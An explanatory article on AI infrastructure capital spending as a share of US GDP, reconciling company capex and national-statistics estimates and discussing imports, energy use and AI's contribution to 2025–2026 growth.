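# AI capital spending as a share of GDP, and what it means for electricity, construction and returns

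## Capital expenditure, GDP and data centres: terms and units

AI capital spending is what companies spend on the buildings, machines and power equipment that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. Most of it comes from a few US hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres around the world. These are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of these five at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and cites projections above $800 billion for 2026.

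AI capital spending is large enough to show up in a country's national accounts, the statistics that add up what its economy produces. Economists therefore compare it with gross domestic product (GDP), but their estimates can differ widely. For the United States, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, while *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), gives about 2½ per cent by the autumn. Much of the gap comes from what each estimate includes.

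### What a data centre costs, and for what

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. It differs from an ordinary data centre mainly in using much more power in the same space. The computers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI. A standard AI rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing) and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. Many older data centres would need extensive rebuilding to house such racks.

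A data centre's cost is made up of computing equipment, the building and power supply. For a 200-megawatt campus, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates these at $5.6 billion, $2.2 billion and $0.4 billion respectively, or $8.2 billion in all. A Columbia Business School slide deck itemises the costs of the same campus. GPU servers account for 70 per cent of the equipment cost and networking for 15 per cent, with storage, ordinary processors and racks making up the rest. The power cost covers substations, upgrades to high-voltage lines, and the grid connection, meaning the studies, approvals and equipment a large user needs before it can draw power from the public grid.

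"Building" is a slightly misleading name for the middle block, because the electrical and cooling systems each cost more than the structure that houses them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three Bank of Italy economists, puts the cost of an AI data centre at about $4.5 million per rack. That includes $3 million for the rack itself, $0.53 million for electrical systems, $0.38 million for cooling and $0.24 million for the structure.

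Their figure leaves out power plants because it assumes that the owner buys its electricity. Some companies build their own. For example, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, relies on on-site gas generators at first and connects to the grid later. Including power generation raises an estimate, as does including more of the supply chain. A Bank for International Settlements bulletin uses a definition of AI-related investment that can include chip factories.

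### From capital expenditure to GDP

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on assets that last for years. It excludes running costs such as electricity, wages, water and repairs. In its accounts, the company spreads an asset's price over its assumed useful life, and the yearly charge is called depreciation.

The nearest equivalent of capital expenditure (capex) in the national accounts is fixed investment, which is spending on structures, equipment and intellectual property, such as software, that producers use for more than a year. Capex also includes land, which GDP leaves out because it is not produced, though land is only about 3 per cent of the cost per rack in the Bank of Italy breakdown. When hyperscalers rent data centres from developers, the spending may be counted in the developer's capex. The national accounts record the new building once, whoever owns it.

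The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, measures fixed investment before deducting depreciation. A company that scraps its old servers and buys $100 of new ones adds $100 to investment, even if its computing capacity does not increase.

GDP is the value of everything produced within a country in a period. To avoid double counting, it excludes goods that producers use up in making other goods. A chip inside a server counts once, in the price of the server, so anyone who adds chip makers' sales to data-centre spending counts the chip twice. BEA's *Glossary* (2016) gives the sum by type of buyer:

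GDP = consumption + investment + government + exports − imports

AI can enter GDP through any of these terms. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, and a company's new servers are investment. The defence department's spending on rented computing is government spending. A foreign firm that rents capacity in a US data centre adds to US exports. A carmaker's AI subscription appears only indirectly, through the cars it sells.

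The GDP equation subtracts imports, which can make it seem that buying foreign goods lowers GDP. *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, gives the example of a buyer who spends $30,000 on a foreign car. Consumption rises by $30,000 and the equation subtracts the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change. BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2022) explains that statisticians count everything people and firms buy and then subtract the foreign part, because their data on purchases mostly do not separate domestic goods from foreign ones.

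If a US firm installs $100 of servers, $70 of which was made abroad, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30. The $30 is the value added in the US, such as final assembly, delivery, installation and the seller's margin.

The import share varies widely between cost blocks. Furman assumes that imports supply close to 90 per cent of the computers, 80 per cent of the communication equipment and only about 10 per cent of the construction, which averages out at 75 per cent. On those figures, $100 of computers adds roughly $10 to US GDP and $100 of construction adds roughly $90. Furman thinks the true import share could be higher. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest that the accounts may instead understate the contribution to US GDP, because a US chip designer earns large profits on chips made in Asia, and part of that income may be missed if it does not appear as exports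 of services.

### Share, contribution and level

The same spending can be compared with GDP in several ways, and news reports often switch between them. For example, firms in a small economy might buy $50 of servers in one year and $100 in each of the next two, with 70 per cent imported each year and prices unchanged.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $10,000 | $10,200 | $10,400 |
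| Spending on servers | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Imported part | $35 | $70 | $70 |
| Share of GDP | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Contribution to growth, net of imports | – | 0.15 points | 0 |
| GDP compared with a world without the servers (direct effect only) | +0.15% | +0.3% | +0.3% |

The *share of GDP* is the year's spending divided by the year's GDP. The spending includes servers wherever they were made, so a share of 1 per cent does not mean that servers make up 1 per cent of what the country produced.

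The *contribution to growth* depends on the change in spending. In year 2 the economy grows by 2 per cent. Investment in servers rises by $50, which adds 0.5 percentage points to growth, and imports rise by $35, which subtracts 0.35 points. The net contribution is 0.15 points, less than a tenth of the year's growth. Ignoring the imports would put it at a quarter. In year 3 firms spend the same amount as in year 2, so the contribution is zero.

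The *level* of GDP compared with a world without the spending is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe that world. The table shows only the direct effect. A building boom also pushes up interest rates and electricity prices, which discourages other investment, and some of the workers and money would have gone to other uses. Estimating the full effect therefore requires a model of the whole economy. Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting, to compare the actual economy with one in which this kind of investment had kept to its 2015–2022 trend. The estimated gain in GDP was about 0.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which is small compared with spending of about 2½ per cent of GDP.

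Spending that makes up a small share of GDP can account for a large share of GDP growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software were only 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Furman thought the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, because lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have brought some growth elsewhere, though many readers took the figure to mean that it would have stood still. The 92 per cent is also calculated without deducting imports.

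### Prices, quarters and borders

Nominal values use the prices of the day. Real values remove the effect of price changes, and headline growth rates are real. A share of GDP should use nominal figures for both spending and GDP, because the components of BEA's inflation-adjusted series do not add up to the total and so cannot be used to calculate shares.

Nominal and real investment differ greatly for computers, because BEA treats better quality as greater quantity. If a company spends $100 on servers in each of two years and the second batch is twice as good by BEA's measure, nominal investment is flat and real investment doubles. Real growth in data-centre construction, by contrast, lags nominal growth because building costs have risen, according to Epoch AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that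 prices of data-centre inputs such as memory chips have also risen. Part of a rise in nominal spending may therefore buy no extra machines.

US quarterly figures usually come as annual rates, which are calculated differently for amounts of money and for growth. BEA multiplies a quarterly amount by four, so $210 billion of spending in one quarter appears as $840 billion. That is the total for a year at the same pace, and the actual total may be quite different. For growth, BEA compounds the quarterly change over four quarters. Carpinelli and colleagues report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew by 104 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but this is an annual rate, and the rise over the previous quarter was a little under 20 per cent.

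GDP covers production inside a country, whatever the owner's nationality. BEA gives the example of a US company's car plant in Great Britain, whose output is not part of US GDP. Similarly, a data centre that Microsoft builds in Ireland is investment in Ireland. Companies, however, report their capex worldwide. When Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in June, it promised only that more than half would be in the United States.

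Epoch AI estimates that roughly 70 per cent of hyperscaler capex is in the US. If so, dividing the companies' worldwide capex by US GDP overstates their US spending as a share of GDP by more than 40 per cent. The worldwide total also includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out companies outside the group.

The alternative is to start from national statistics, which by design cover only investment within the country. They have categories for computers and data-centre buildings but none for AI, so the analyst has to decide how much of each category to count as AI spending.

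### Power and energy

The industry often gives the size of a data centre in units of power, the rate at which it uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. Energy is the total electricity used over a period, and a country's use is usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to 1,000 gigawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, a year, about as much as the city of Seattle uses. Van Nieuwerburgh equates a constant 200 MW with the use of 170,000 average US households, which makes 1 GW equivalent to about 850,000 households. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) rounds this to a million homes.

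A data centre's capacity in gigawatts can refer to the power drawn by its chips, its servers, all its computing equipment or the whole facility. Each of these includes the one before, and the facility total adds cooling, lighting and power losses. Epoch AI finds that facility power is typically about 1.3 times the capacity of the computing equipment, while Van Nieuwerburgh uses 1.2. The cost per gigawatt also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's estimate of the typical cost in late 2025 was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

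Data centres also do not run at full power all year. In a cost model of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, Epoch AI assumes 71 per cent utilisation and adds 14 per cent for cooling and other overheads. Such a site would draw about 0.81 GW on average and use about 7.1 TWh a year.

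## The United States in 2026: the share of GDP spent on AI infrastructure

Estimates of US spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 range from 0.8 to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Some analysts add up companies' reported capital spending, and others start from national statistics.

### Adding up company accounts

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on capex in 2025, or 1.2 per cent of US GDP, and were forecast to spend $755 billion, or 2.4 per cent, in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculated these shares by the simplest method, adding up the largest spenders' capex and dividing it by GDP. It used them as the starting point for a model of the productivity gains that would justify the spending. The figures for past years come from the cash-flow statements in the companies' annual reports, and those for 2026 come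 mostly from the guidance that managers publish for investors. Microsoft gives its guidance only on conference calls, so its figure is the middle of a range that draws on analysts' estimates.

The four largest spenders raised their combined capital spending guidance from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in late October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally. The table shows both sets of figures in billions of dollars.

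| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (four firms) |

The four firms are on course to meet the October guidance. They spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. That leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers of computing capacity were delivering late. Including Oracle's $65 billion, and using the midpoint of each range, the five-firm total for 2026 is now about $795 billion.

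The GDP estimate also needs updating. Wachter and Wachter assumed that GDP in current prices would grow by 3 per cent a year, which gives $31.5 trillion for 2026. Growth has been faster, largely because of inflation. In the second quarter, current-dollar GDP rose at an annual rate of 8.0 per cent and real GDP at 1.5 per cent, according to BEA. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) equates $581 billion with 1.8 per cent of US GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. On that base, the four firms' October guidance comes to about 2.3 per cent of GDP, and the five-firm total to 2.5 per cent.

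The 2025 total is less reliable than it looks, because two of the five companies do not report by calendar year. Microsoft's $65 billion covers July 2024 to June 2025, while its 2026 forecast covers January to December 2026. Neither column includes the $49 billion it spent from July to December 2025. About $21 billion of Oracle's spending is missing for the same reason.

In April, Microsoft forecast capex of $190 billion for 2026, up 61 per cent on the year before (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which puts calendar 2025 at about $118 billion. Using $118 billion instead of $65 billion raises the five-firm total for 2025 to $434 billion, or 1.4 per cent of GDP. Two other estimates are close to this total. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, also gives 1.4 per cent, up from 0.3 per cent in 2019, and McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* puts the hyperscalers'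 investment in 2025 at $436 billion. The increase from 2025 to 2026 is therefore closer to 80 per cent than to the doubling in the table.

Part of that correction comes from leases. Microsoft's cash spending in calendar 2025 was about $83 billion, calculated from the quarterly figures and growth rates that Wachter and Wachter list. Most of the remaining $35 billion is probably finance leases. A finance lease is similar to buying a building on credit, and the tenant accounts for it much like a purchase. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting, and the tenant treats the payments as a running cost, not as capex. Microsoft's guidance includes finance leases, Meta's includes the yearly repayments on them, and the cash-flow figures of Amazon and Alphabet exclude them.

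From July 2026 Microsoft assumes that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which its capex figure excludes. CFO Dive reports that this accounting change cut the company's capex guidance for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, although the finance chief, Amy Hood, said that its investment plans had not otherwise changed. The effect on the share of GDP is only 0.05 percentage points, but it could grow, because by March 2026 Microsoft had signed leases worth $197 billion, mainly for data centres, that had yet to begin.

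Higher prices for memory chips and other components have the opposite effect and account for about $25 billion of Microsoft's original $190 billion, or roughly an eighth.

### From worldwide capex to AI investment in the US

Goldman Sachs' economists tried to correct the company totals for spending abroad, for spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and for the companies that the usual count leaves out. They started from the analysts' consensus for hyperscaler capex in 2026, $794 billion, and made four changes:

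- They added the forecast capex of other listed US companies with links to AI, of important private AI companies (from press reports) and of AI-related companies abroad.
- They subtracted what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. They treated the less directly involved and foreign companies in the same way, but counted all the capex of the private AI companies.
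- Where possible, they removed finance leases, because the company that owns the leased equipment may already have reported it as capex.
- They divided the total between the US and other countries, mainly according to where companies had announced projects. They placed the investment of the large Chinese and Korean companies outside the US.

AI infrastructure spending in 2026 is an estimated $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9 per cent of world GDP. The US accounts for $581 billion of that, or 1.8 per cent of US GDP. The usual hyperscaler total therefore understates world spending by about $200 billion and overstates US spending by about the same amount.

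Goldman Sachs concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, and that it may have counted some equipment twice where companies do not report leases separately. It therefore made two further estimates. The first is based on how far the profits of companies supplying the AI buildout have exceeded what analysts projected in 2022. The second uses official US statistics to measure the rise in AI investment, and trade data to extend the result to other economies. Both came out at about $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the US. The agreement is reassuring, but the profits estimate also starts from 2022, so it cannot show whether 2022 is the right baseline.

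Amazon's spending shows how that baseline can overstate AI investment. By Fitzgerald's count, the company spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including finance leases, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, AWS. The other $27.6 billion, up from about $11 billion a quarter earlier, went to the rest of the company, which runs warehouses and delivery and is building a satellite network. Amazon's capex for all of 2022 was $64 billion, so three quarters of non-cloud spending at the latest rate would exceed the entire baseline, and Goldman Sachs' method would count the excess as AI. The method can also understate AI investment, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI and companies may have cut other projects since then to pay for it.

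### Working from national statistics

An analyst who starts from national statistics has to separate AI from other investment. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an Epoch AI data note, builds an estimate from three parts.

Computers are the largest part of AI infrastructure spending. BEA publishes a series for private investment in computers and peripheral equipment, which includes ordinary office machines. Juniewicz took the trend in that series' share of GDP from 2015 to 2022, extended it to the present, and attributed everything above it to AI. She then added spending on data centre construction, which the Census Bureau reports monthly.

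BEA's only series for networking equipment combines data centre switches with telecoms gear, so Juniewicz used market data. Arista, which makes switches, has about 19 per cent of the world market for data centre Ethernet switches, and 91 per cent of its switch revenue comes from data centres. Its revenue therefore implies a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. Juniewicz assigned 70 per cent of that to the US and added an estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, a rival type that AI data centres also use. The networking estimate is the least certain of the three parts, but its Ethernet portion is only about $25 billion a year, so a 50 per cent error there would change the result by 0.04 percentage points of GDP.

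In the first quarter of 2026, AI-related spending on computing infrastructure was about 0.8 per cent of GDP. Spending on all computing infrastructure, AI and non-AI, was about 1.5 per cent, compared with an average of 0.7 per cent in 2015–2022. Epoch AI's overview of AI data centres gives 1.4 per cent for the same quarter, which probably covers a similar scope to the 1.5 per cent total.

There is some evidence for the assumption that growth above trend is AI. Epoch AI found that investment in computers since mid-2023 has moved closely with net imports of GPUs and with Nvidia's revenue from US customers, which suggests that office computers were not behind the rise. However, the assumption gets weaker with time. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that other trends increasingly affect the gap between the old trend line and the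 actual figures. For example, if companies are buying fewer ordinary computers to afford AI servers, the true AI share is higher than 0.8 per cent, though on these data it cannot exceed the total of 1.5 per cent.

Soto and colleagues recommend tracking company capex, data centre construction and computer investment together, because each measure is incomplete. Construction, for example, is an early signal because the building goes up before the servers arrive, but it leaves out most of a data centre's value.

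Estimates based on official statistics are much larger if they include software. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* adds up investment in data centres, computers and all software and gets more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5 per cent of GDP. More than $750 billion of that is software, much of it unrelated to AI, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

### Reconciling the estimates

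| Estimate | Period | Amount | Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter | 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | All capex of five US firms, worldwide |
| The same, with Microsoft's calendar-year figure | 2025 | $434 billion | 1.4% | As above, with Microsoft's finance leases |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2026 | $755 billion | 2.4% | All capex of five US firms, worldwide |
| October guidance plus Oracle | 2026 | $795 billion | 2.5% | All capex of five US firms, worldwide |
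| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | $581 billion | 1.8% | Capex above 2022 levels, many more firms, US only |
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | About $250 billion a year | 0.8% | Computers above trend, data centres, networking, US only |
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | About $470 billion a year | 1.5% | All computing infrastructure, US only |
| Furman | Autumn 2026 | – | About 2½% | Computers, communication equipment and construction, US only |

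Location makes the biggest difference to the share. If 70 per cent of hyperscaler capex is in the US, as Epoch AI estimates, excluding the rest cuts the five-firm total of $795 billion by about $240 billion, or three quarters of a percentage point of GDP. Excluding ordinary spending, taken as the $155 billion the five firms spent in 2022, lowers the share by half a point. Because the two adjustments overlap, together they leave about $450 billion, or 1.4 per cent of GDP.

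Counting more companies raises the figure again. Wachter and Wachter expect firms outside the five they count to spend about $95 billion on capex in 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025. The largest are xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and CoreWeave, a "neocloud" that rents out computing capacity. Adding them does not double-count the hyperscalers' spending, because a hyperscaler that buys computing from CoreWeave records the payment as a running cost. If all $95 billion is spent in the US, the total reaches about $545 billion, or 1.7 per cent of GDP. That is close to Goldman Sachs' 1.8 per cent, and the other listed and foreign firms in Goldman's count could easily account for the difference.

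Capex totals may still miss some hardware, because Oracle's customers often buy the chips themselves and install them in Oracle's data centres, or pay for them in advance. Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the peak of construction the computing equipment in those data centres will be worth 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle reports as capex. A total includes the difference only if it counts the customers' own spending.

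Juniewicz's estimate of 0.8 per cent is lower partly because of timing. The five firms spent about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $600 billion. That is 1.9 per cent of GDP, or about 1.0 per cent after the same deductions for location and 2022 spending. In the third quarter the four largest firms spent 60 per cent more than in the first, and their guidance for the whole year is about 40 per cent above the first quarter's annual rate. If the AI investment in the national statistics grows at the same pace, Juniewicz's method would give about 1.1 per cent for the full year.

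Timing does not explain the rest of the gap to 1.8 per cent. Official figures may be too low because, as Apricitas notes, statisticians struggle to track spending on computer parts. The choice of categories probably matters too, because Goldman Sachs also used official statistics and reached nearly $600 billion. Furman's figure of about 2½ per cent is for a later quarter, and it probably includes all investment in computers and communication equipment, not only the part above trend.

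The evidence supports a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.8 per cent of GDP for AI infrastructure built in the United States in 2026. I put more weight on the upper half of that range because company accounts record hardware that the official series may miss. The familiar figure of 2.5 per cent instead compares the worldwide investment of five American companies with US GDP.

### How the US compares with other countries

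In a June 2026 country comparison, the economic research firm TS Lombard forecast that the world would spend $800 billion on AI and data centres in 2026, with more than 80 per cent of it in the United States (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, Forbes). That is at least $640 billion, or 2 per cent of US GDP. Another version of the article, *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, gives the shares for other economies.

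| | AI spending in 2026, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| United States | about 2% |
| Norway | 0.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.7% |
| China (data centres) | about 0.4% |
| Eurozone | about 0.2% |
| Canada | about 0.15% |

The US is probably far ahead of every other large economy, but the figures for the other countries are much less certain. TS Lombard's world total of $800 billion is about what analysts expect the US hyperscalers alone to spend, and it leaves less than $160 billion for every country outside the US. Goldman Sachs' total of $1 trillion leaves about $420 billion. That is about 0.5 per cent of those countries' combined GDP, which is close to $80 trillion on Goldman Sachs' figures, compared with about 0.2 per cent under TS Lombard's total. If Goldman Sachs is right, countries outside the US spend on average a larger share of GDP than TS Lombard assigns to China.

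One possible reason is that TS Lombard counted some foreign projects under the home country of the company that pays for them. A Microsoft data centre in Europe would then raise the US figure and lower the European one. This would help explain why the US share is above 80 per cent even though Epoch AI estimates that about 30 per cent of hyperscaler capex goes abroad.

What the figures cover also varies by country. China's 0.4 per cent is for data centres, while the US figure is for AI and data centre infrastructure. International comparisons often have this problem. *Measuring AI investment*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that some national figures are money already spent, while others are budget allocations or political plans covering several years. Some cover only research, and others include military uses. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published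 a common method for comparing the EU with the US, the UK, Canada and Japan.

In a small economy, a single project can change the ranking. Norway's GDP is roughly $500 billion, so 0.7 per cent of it is about $3.5 billion, less than half of the $8.2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for one 200-megawatt campus. Norway could fall far in that ranking in the year after such a campus opens.

The Federal Reserve (2025) reports that private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the US, about $50 billion in the EU, $28 billion in the UK, $15 billion in Canada and $6 billion in Japan. The US leads just as clearly on this measure as on TS Lombard's, but some of the other countries change order. Canada's economy is only about a ninth the size of the EU's, so it invested more than the EU relative to GDP, whereas TS Lombard places it below the eurozone.

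## The United States since 2025: how much the spending adds to growth

Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and much of the debate about AI and growth goes back to that figure. The share is large partly because growth was slow. On the figures available at the time, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 per cent in the second, an average of 1.6 per cent. Equipment and software contributed about 1.5 percentage points of that average, and everything else about 0.1.

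Furman pointed out that other spending would have grown faster without the boom. The 92 per cent figure is also a poor measure of AI's contribution for statistical reasons. Information-processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers, and much business software has little to do with AI. The calculation does not subtract imports. The share also changes whenever statisticians revise the growth rate. The BEA data charted in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) now show growth of 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 4 per cent in the second. If equipment and software still contributed 1.5 points, their share would drop from 92 to a little over 70 per cent. Contributions in percentage points are therefore more reliable than shares of growth.

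### Deducting imports

Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of computers, peripherals and parts from the same kind of investment. This reduced its contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third.

The correction was largest in the first quarter because imports of computers and peripherals rose at an annual rate of 236 per cent, more than twice as fast as investment in them. The third-quarter contribution was low because growth in software investment slowed from an annual rate of 27 per cent to 3 per cent, and businesses invest about three times as much in software as in computers.

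Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that AI spending contributed an average of around 20 per cent of GDP growth over the nine months. Their rounded quarterly figures give 15 per cent, or 1.1 of the total 7.5 points. The investment bank Evercore ISI reached a similar figure for the first half of the year after deducting imports, and 70 per cent before deducting them. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the three quarters, or about 60 per cent of the total.

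Deducting imports one quarter at a time makes AI's contribution look too small while importers are building up stocks and too large while they are running them down. In principle, a server counts as an import when it enters the country and as investment when a company buys it for use. In between, it is part of a dealer's inventory, which these calculations leave out.

Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes some of this noise. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, the ING economist Knightley made this comparison for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Information-processing equipment, software and data centre construction accounted for 50 per cent of growth, and computers and software alone for 44 per cent. When Knightley added data centres to the narrower measure and subtracted net imports of computers and semiconductors, the share was 36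 per cent. Knightley put AI's contribution at about a third, because some of this spending has nothing to do with AI.

Imports make much less difference in Knightley's figures than in the Bank of Italy's, probably in part because of how he treats prices. He adjusted imports for inflation with a producer price index for electronic components, so the faster that index rises, the less import volumes appear to grow. In current dollars, the US trade deficit in computers and chips widened from $20 billion to more than $40 billion a month in two years. The annual deficit therefore grew by at least $120 billion each year, or nearly 0.4 per cent of GDP. If GDP grew by about 2 per cent, lowering the share of growth from 44 to 36 per cent subtracts only about 0.2 points for imports. Unless higher prices explain roughly half of the wider deficit, a third of growth is too high an estimate.

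### The third quarter of 2026

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Second-quarter growth was 2.2 per cent, revised up from 1.5 per cent. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at 5.8 per cent, faster than GDP, partly because imported goods met some of the extra demand.

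AI equipment was a large part of that demand. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports from the first estimate that real business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 per cent, the fastest since 2020, and real investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent. Prices of that equipment rose at a rate of 13.1 per cent, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026), so spending on it in dollars grew at a rate of about 55 per cent.

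The net effect of AI spending on GDP was close to zero. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post by Menzie Chinn on the economics blog Econbrowser, compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. The second GDP estimate raised both, and their contributions to growth were roughly equal and opposite. Other estimates are consistent with this. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Analysts at the Russian firm Eyler calculated that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 points, according to Kommersant's *AI Equipment Imports Cut US GDP Growth in the Third Quarter* (2026). Chinn's comparison leaves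 out data centre and power station construction, most of which is domestic, so the net contribution was probably a little above zero.

An imported server counts against GDP as an import, but it also adds to investment or, if it stays in a warehouse, to inventories. Kommersant considered only the imports when it concluded that AI spending was holding back US growth. Inventories rose in the third quarter, and in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton identified them as the main change from the quarter before. Some importers were also buying early because a 15 per cent tariff on products made from polysilicon, the material of chip wafers, was due to take effect on 4 December.

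Goldman Sachs expects AI's net contribution to growth to remain small. In its November 2026 forecast, reported in Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), AI adds 4.3 percentage points to business investment growth in 2027 but only 0.2 points to GDP growth. The GDP figure rises to 0.6 points if it includes semiconductor investment, which the bank believes the statistics undercount. The bank expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4 per cent of GDP. This estimate covers a broader range of spending than its $581 billion estimate for 2026.

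| Period | Contribution to growth before deducting imports | After deducting imports |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 1.5 points (Furman) | About 0.45 points (Carpinelli and colleagues) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | – | 0.2 points (Carpinelli and colleagues) |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44–50% of growth (Knightley) | 36% of growth (Knightley) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 1.3 points (Slok) | Close to zero (Econbrowser) |
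| 2027, forecast | – | 0.2 points, or 0.6 with semiconductors (Goldman Sachs) |

### Investment that official data may miss

Goldman Sachs' two forecasts differ because BEA counts chips only in the price of the finished product that contains them. This method can miss spending when a hyperscaler buys chips and has them built into servers for its own use, because there may be no sale of a finished server for BEA to record.

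If a hyperscaler imports $100 of chips this way, correct accounts add $100 to investment and subtract $100 as imports, leaving GDP unchanged. If BEA records the import but misses the investment, measured GDP is $100 too low. Fixing the error would raise the chips' measured contribution to GDP from −$100 to zero, and no higher, because they were made abroad.

In September 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had raised real US economic activity by about $160 billion since 2022, of which official statistics had recorded only about $45 billion, according to *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. The unrecorded $115 billion is about 0.4 per cent of GDP. The bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, nevertheless described the effect of AI investment on growth in 2025 as "basically, zero", Tom's Hardware reported. The two positions are compatible if Hatzius meant measured growth, since 0.4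 per cent of GDP over about three years is little more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Klein (2025), in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, also arrived at 0.4 per cent, using a different method. In the official data, GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent larger than it would have been if spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres had followed its 2011–2022 trend. If the data fully included the capex of the five largest spenders, the difference would be about 0.6 per cent. That figure is probably too high if Klein used the companies' worldwide totals, because around 30 per cent of hyperscaler capex goes abroad.

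Industry statistics, which measure what each industry produces instead of what buyers spend, give some support to the idea of an undercount. Using them, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 per cent of growth in the half-year. Their spending-based figures for the same quarters were 0.3 and 0.6. But the industry figures also include production of ordinary electronics and IT services, so they overstate AI's part.

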